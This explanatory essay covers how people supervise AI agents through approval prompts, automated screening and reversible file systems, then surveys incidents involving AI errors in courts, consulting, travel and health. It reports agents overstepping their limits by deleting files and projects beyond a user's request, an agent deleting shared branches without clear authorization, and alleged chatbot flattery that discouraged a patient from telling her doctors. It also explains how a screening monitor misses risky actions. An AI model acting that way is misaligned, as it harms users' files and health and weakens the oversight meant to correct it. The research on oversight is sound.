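Other people don't fit any of the four descriptions. They know the answer may be wrong and could look it up, but decide it isn't worth the time. One respondent put this down to laziness, and another said having to check seems to defeat the purpose of AI. These people are more likely to check if doing so takes ten seconds instead of ten minutes, and they don't need another reminder that AI makes mistakes.

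## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools to edit files, send email or buy tickets. A false reply about ibuprofen can't hurt a patient until she takes the tablets, so she has until then to check it. With an agent, she may not get that chance, because it could delete the wrong file before she has read anything.

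Many agents therefore stop before some actions and ask the user to allow or refuse them, a request called an approval prompt. The user then has to supervise the agent's actions as well as its finished work, because checking the work alone isn't enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. The program may work perfectly even though the agent deleted something unrelated along the way.

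### Tidying a folder

Suppose the patient asks an agent to tidy a folder of hospital letters, test results and photos, and to remove the duplicates. The agent might ask her to approve these four (made-up) steps:

| Step | What the prompt shows | What she needs to know | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | `ls` | Whether the file names are private | Nothing has changed, but the agent has seen the names |
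| Create a folder for results | `mkdir Results` | Very little | Yes |
| Move photos to the existing Photos folder | `mv *.jpg Photos/` | Whether that folder already has photos with the same names | Usually, but not if one photo has replaced another |
| Delete duplicates | `rm *"(1)"*` | Whether these files are really copies | Not without a backup |

The last command deletes every file with "(1)" in its name. Browsers often add "(1)" when someone downloads a second file with the same name. If the hospital calls every test result "results.pdf", "results (1).pdf" could be her latest kidney test. The command also skips the recycle bin. To catch the mistake, she would have to understand the command, work out which files it matches and know what is in them.

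Real prompts can be even harder to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a dense script to check whether the file existed, make the change and search for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files, so a user who wanted to change one word could end up permitting many later edits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

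Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In some cases similar to the tidying task, agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to post about a serious loss than about a file they got back from the bin, so these figures can't show how often agents destroy files.

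### The user as customer and overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on users to supervise agents is self-defeating. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder wants it done quickly, but supervising the agent means judging every action, which slows the job down. Most of the agent's requests for approval are routine, so she gradually stops paying attention to what she approves, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even an attentive user would struggle to follow the agent's plans, reasoning and use of tools, which come faster than she can review them.

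Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve work instead of doing it lose skill, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. They describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, so tired users who approve any confident summary push the agent towards writing confident summaries.

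This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence of fatigue includes developers' accounts of finding supervision dull. Its evidence of lost skill comes largely from studies of other kinds of work, such as the Polish colonoscopy study and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Approving an agent's actions may well have similar effects, but those studies didn't test it, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

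One objection is that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user must authorize a series of actions as it works. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first point is stronger, because people could still adapt to a changing tool by learning to use it more cautiously.

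Others think better explanations and activity logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can relieve fatigue. They want organizations to require breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the task without AI, though someone using an agent to tidy a folder at home has no colleagues to rotate with.

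They also argue that people need oversight for now, because making agents follow people's wishes reliably enough to do without it would take advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight if users prefer the fluent, agreeable outputs that make them less careful.

### What Claude Code users approve

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that people accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. The rate could be this high because people approve requests without looking, or because most of the requests are sound.

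Let b be the share of requests that the user should refuse, s the share of those that she does refuse, and f the share of sound requests that she refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − s)

A user's approval rate does not show how well she checks requests unless we also know which requests were bad. If 7% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 93%. If 1% are bad, a user who refuses 7% of requests at random also approves 93%, but she lets through almost all of the bad ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

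*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, shows how users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more. People with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, typically lasting around 45 seconds.)

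Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That would count against the idea that long use simply makes people passive. But experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

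Monitoring also works only if the user can intervene in time or repair the damage afterwards. A developer can usually stop an agent that is writing a bad function and restore the previous version, but an agent can delete a file in a fraction of a second, before the user can stop it.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. At that rate, a task with 300 actions would include two or three that the user couldn't undo, among many that hardly matter. People are bad at spotting rare targets, so asking the user to approve all 300 is a poor way to draw attention to those two or three.

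Claude classified these actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in reducing that friction. Its data show that many users stop approving each action when they can, but don't show whether those users are safer afterwards.

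### How experienced developers supervise agents

Usage data can't show what users are thinking, so Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, agreeing a plan with it, and splitting the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

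They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, and one of them read and approved every line. Many took shortcuts, such as checking the plan instead of the code, skimming the agent's summary, or relying on tests. Tests can be a good shortcut, but only if they cover what matters. Checking the plan is less reliable, because the agent may not follow it.

Developers also deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer reviewed every line and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." In the simple model, the developer made the check but may have had little chance of finding a subtle error.

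Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews, from summer 2025, are good evidence that such habits exist but can't show how many errors they let through. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them mostly gave agents small tasks. People who give an agent a whole day's work may have more reason to watch it.

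### People who don't write software

The patient has no tests to run on her folder and may not understand the commands. Yan (2026) studied people closer to her position in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the experiment, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip.

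The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them and included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass, and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan described each action in plain language, so unreadable commands were not a problem.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action an AI agent proposed. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. Twelve of the 34 approved a permanent deletion.

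Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unnecessary actions falls to 32%. Participants also had no real timesheet to lose and might have been more careful with their own files. But more than a third of the requests went beyond the task, so unwanted actions were much easier to notice than they would be in ordinary use.

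These results also help interpret the 93% approval rate in Claude Code. If only 1% of requests had gone beyond the task and people had behaved the same way, they would have approved 93.6% of all requests. Users can therefore have a very high approval rate even if they refuse most of the actions they should refuse, though in this case they would still approve two in five of those actions.

### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

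In another of Yan's groups, fewer prompts saved people effort, but there is no sign that they judged each request better. A model reviewed each action first, allowed eight necessary ones automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. It would be hard to choose the prompts much better than this, yet people still approved 46.1% of the unnecessary actions.

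The order of requests can matter too. Moving files to a temporary folder is harmless, and so is emptying that folder, unless the agent has just moved the only copies there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes approval prompts that link each action to earlier ones and show their combined consequences.

Users can also set limits in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unnecessary actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, which weakens the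 comparison. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Only 16 of the rules were firm "never" rules, but they blocked 31 unnecessary actions without another decision from the user. However, a rule against all spending would also have stopped the agent from booking the ride to the airport that the task required. Permissions are more useful when they are narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The researchers tested a version in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, so a careless click permitted less.

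The patient could similarly limit the agent to the folder she wants tidied. That would protect the rest of her computer but not the kidney test, which is in that folder. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project folder, so such a limit would not have prevented the harm in more than half of the cases.

### Automated screening and reversible actions

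In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model screens risky actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's arguments, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent tries to delete them from a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The screening model should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent.

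In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

If the screening model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and the user takes over. Because only blocked actions trigger the user's review, it can't reduce the 17% of dangerous actions that the model wrongly allows. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than switching off all prompts but is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

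When an agent's actions can be undone, less depends on anyone's judgment at the moment of approval. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can work without asking about every command, and the user sees which files it added, changed, moved or deleted before any of this affects the originals. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were still in the separate area, where the user could reject them.

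The patient would then see "results (1).pdf" in a list of deleted files. She might still miss it, especially if the list had 200 entries, but she could read its name and open it before deciding. An ordinary backup would let her recover the file even if she noticed the loss a month later.

Backups and staging areas can't undo sending an email or exposing a private document, so an agent still needs permission before it takes actions like these. Users could judge these requests more easily if the prompt described the consequence instead of the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests having prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. The patient would have a much better chance of judging "Permanently delete 14 files, including two test results" than `rm *"(1)"*`.

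## Court cases, medical reports and other incidents

When nobody catches a model's error and it does harm, a court, a doctor or a rescue team may have to work out what went wrong. For each incident, we can ask whether the person knew that a model wrote the text, whether they knew they had to check it, whether they could have done so, and who was held responsible for the error. Courts have punished lawyers who didn't check, and a tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. Lawsuits over what developers owe to people who use their chatbots directly are still pending.

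### Lawyers and invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing the airline over an injury filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief.

Two lawyers were responsible for the brief. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, told the court he hadn't realized that ChatGPT could invent cases. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, didn't know that Schwartz had used ChatGPT and didn't read the cases. Both had a duty to check the cases, however they had been found, and any legal database would have shown that something was wrong.

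According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the decisions when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for continuing to defend the decisions, as well as for the original mistake.

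Later courts have also considered what lawyers do once someone finds the error. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes several of their orders. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer discovered his fake citations before a hearing, told nobody, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

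Using an AI tool made for lawyers is no defence either. In another appeal, a lawyer admitted using one, CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, and the court said that even tools from trusted providers still carry a risk of errors.

### What the database of court filings counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether AI hallucinations in court were a problem. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which the court or tribunal only suspected this. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

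*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted the American entries in October and found 885 from people without a lawyer (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The share from people without lawyers is even higher in Australia, at 81% of 295 cases in a separate database described in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*.

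These shares don't show that lawyers are better at checking, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafts with AI.

The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and says there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the new entries were older cases.

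On the other hand, if people are drafting more filings with AI, a flat count of errors would mean a lower error rate. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, which found signs of AI use in more than a third of the suits filed this year, excluding debt collection.

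A person without legal training could catch many of these errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of cases that don't exist. Anyone can check for a case on CourtListener, a free website. Another 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, which take careful reading to discover, and 20% were false quotations.

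Hicks also describes errors that are even harder to catch. A brief may cite a real case that a later court has overturned, and most of the services that track this charge for it. A brief may also concede a point unnecessarily, which only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

Courts have treated people without lawyers unevenly. A Maine court dismissed one person's complaint and ordered them to pay legal costs. In Western Australia, a man cited authorities that didn't exist and lost his appeal, but was not penalized. Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered a former supermarket employee to pay A$1,230 because he had relied on AI-generated arguments and should have realized that his claim would fail.

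### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants have made the same kind of mistake. In 2025 Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a report on an automated system that penalizes jobseekers. The published version cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors partly because the report credited a colleague with a book she hadn't written. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o.

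Deloitte could have checked the references. Its readers had less reason to check them, because Deloitte didn't disclose in the original report that a model had been involved. A government official reading a report from a large consultancy would reasonably assume that someone had looked up the sources. Rudge happened to have the right knowledge, but nobody had assigned him to check the report.

### Customers and the public

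After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. But Air Canada accepted such requests only before travel, so it refused to refund him.

According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website more than another, so Moffatt didn't need to compare them. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation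 and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt presumably knew that he was talking to a chatbot. He could easily have checked its answer, since the reply linked to the page with the correct policy, but he had no particular reason to. The case is also weaker evidence about language models than people often assume, because the chatbot was probably an older kind of system. Moffatt used it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, though Mondaq's analysis still calls the case the most useful illustration of the problem.

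*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read that bromide could replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. He then used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He came to the hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning.

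The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Like the ibuprofen reply, the statement that bromide can replace chloride was defensible in general but dangerous for this person. He knew he was using a chatbot, and a web search for "sodium bromide" would have turned up a warning. But he had studied nutrition at college, so he may have felt qualified to judge the answer himself.

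The chatbot's role is even less clear in a rescue on Mount Shasta in California. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that three novice hikers reached the summit at about 7 p.m. on 30 August 2026, although rangers recommend turning back at noon. They wandered off their route in the dark, one injured his knee, and they spent the night in a canyon before rangers found them.

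Three hikers who had to be rescued told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and what to pack. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" (El-Bawab, 2026, *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued*). Authorities also said Gemini had advised the hikers to bring less food and water than they needed (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*).

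But the group had also used YouTube and a phone app, the Forest Service said in Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*. Bad advice about water also doesn't explain why they were still climbing seven hours after rangers would have turned back. Phoning the ranger station before they left would probably have helped more than a better chatbot. The sheriff's office later warned hikers not to rely solely on AI.

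### Illness and crisis

Some people can't check an answer because the problem they bring to the chatbot also affects their judgment. Two lawsuits against OpenAI involve people who died, and the claims in both remain unproven.

City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy. Wan worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. The suit alleges that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for going from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days, and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her neurologist told the New York Times that he wouldn't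 have considered reducing the drug, given her history.

The newspaper reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She raised these doubts with the chatbot itself, which sometimes reassured her. If the allegations are right, it also discouraged her from asking her doctor, the check most likely to help. As her dose fell, she described confusion and lost time, so she may have become less able to judge the advice as it became more dangerous.

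OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that the patient had used an older model that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains one of the family's arguments. OpenAI's published rules don't let users override its models' refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice is less binding. The family argues that OpenAI could have made the limit on medication advice just as firm.

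In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorized and unforeseeable use. Its filing also cited a term in which users agree not to rely on output as their only source of truth.

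That clause fits this case badly. The family's main complaint is that ChatGPT agreed with Adam when he needed someone to disagree, not that it gave him a false fact he could have looked up. A teenager in despair is poorly placed to notice that problem. The defence has some force if he deliberately got around safeguards, since no developer can foresee everything users will do, but whether he did so is disputed and is a question for the court.

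The court hasn't ruled on these claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with 11 other suits, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused all of them until another judge could take charge of the group (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs who asked for the grouping allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent on it, tested it too little, and failed to warn them of the risks. The group has since grown to 19 suits, according to *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an announcement by Lanier Law Firm, one of the firms suing OpenAI.

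### Why incidents can't show how often checking fails

Incident reports are good evidence of how a failure unfolds. No ethical experiment could let someone come off an epilepsy drug to see how she would handle her doubts. But they are poor evidence of how often people fail. If N is the number of answers people use, e the share that are wrong, s the catch rate, and r the share of uncaught errors that someone traces to a model and reports, then

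reports = N × e × (1 − s) × r

A database of 100 cases could come from 10,000 uses in which 10% of answers had an uncaught error and 10% of those errors were later reported. It could also come from a million uses in which 1% of answers had an uncaught error and 1% of those errors were later reported. We can count the reports, but we seldom know how many uses there were, what share of answers had an uncaught error, or what share of those errors were reported.

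The share of errors that comes to light also varies widely. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every citation, and the judge often publishes the result. But if ibuprofen slowly damages our patient's kidneys, she may never connect the damage with something she read months earlier, and her doctor may not ask. So thousands of court cases and a handful of medical reports don't show that checking fails more often in law than in medicine.

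Errors that people catch are rarely reported. A pharmacist who spots a bad answer gives the right advice instead, so a collection of incidents makes human checking look worse than it is. Editors also like unusual stories. Rangers on Mount Shasta counted three visitor incidents involving AI this year, but there is no record of how many hikers asked a chatbot what to pack and came home safely.

### Who has to answer for the error

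| Incident | Knew a model wrote it? | Knew they had to check? | Could they have checked? | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Schwartz did, LoDuca didn't | Yes, as lawyers | Yes | The lawyers and their firm |
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte did; the original didn't tell readers | Deloitte had a duty to | Yes | Deloitte, through a partial refund |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Presumably | No | Yes, with one click | Air Canada |
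| Bromide poisoning | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with a web search | Nobody |
| Mount Shasta rescue | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by asking rangers | Nobody, though the sheriff's office criticized the planning |
| Wan's death (alleged) | Yes | She had doubts | Yes at first, by asking her doctor | Undecided |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (alleged) | Presumably | OpenAI's terms required it | Doubtful | Undecided |

Moffatt could have found the right policy with one click, but the tribunal didn't hold that against him. The lawyers in *Mata* could also have checked easily, and the judge punished them for not doing so. Ease of checking therefore doesn't explain who had to pay. The difference is that the lawyers had submitted the invented cases to the court, while Air Canada had provided its chatbot for customers like Moffatt.

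The two decisions are therefore fairly consistent. Whoever presents a model's output to others, whether a lawyer or an airline, is responsible for it and can't blame the software. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organizations and professionals verify output, not just on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes a supporting argument that a company is liable for mistakes in summaries by writers it hires, so excusing mistakes by AI would reward it for replacing them.

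Courts treat the two differently in other ways. A lawyer's penalty is meant to punish and deter, so it depends on her honesty and may include suspension. Air Canada only had to compensate one customer for his loss, and the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, not whether it had acted in bad faith.

Neither kind of payment gives much reason to check. Vaquill found dollar figures for 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If checking a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time, a $3,000 penalty justifies the check only if skipping it carries at least a 10% chance of incurring the penalty. Her reputation, her licence and her client's case are better reasons to check. Air Canada's C$812 would pay for very little review of a chatbot's answers, although the total would grow quickly if every misled customer claimed.

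As Mondaq's analysis notes, *Moffatt* does not make it reasonable for customers to rely on every answer from a company's chatbot. A warning that answers may contain errors still matters, but it matters less if the company puts the chatbot inside an official app, gives it access to the customer's account, and makes human staff hard to reach.

Our patient's legal position could therefore depend on where she asked about ibuprofen. If a chatbot on her pharmacy's website had access to her prescriptions and told her the tablets were fine, she could argue, as Moffatt did, that she had no reason to doubt it. If she asked ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that she had agreed in its terms to check the answer herself.
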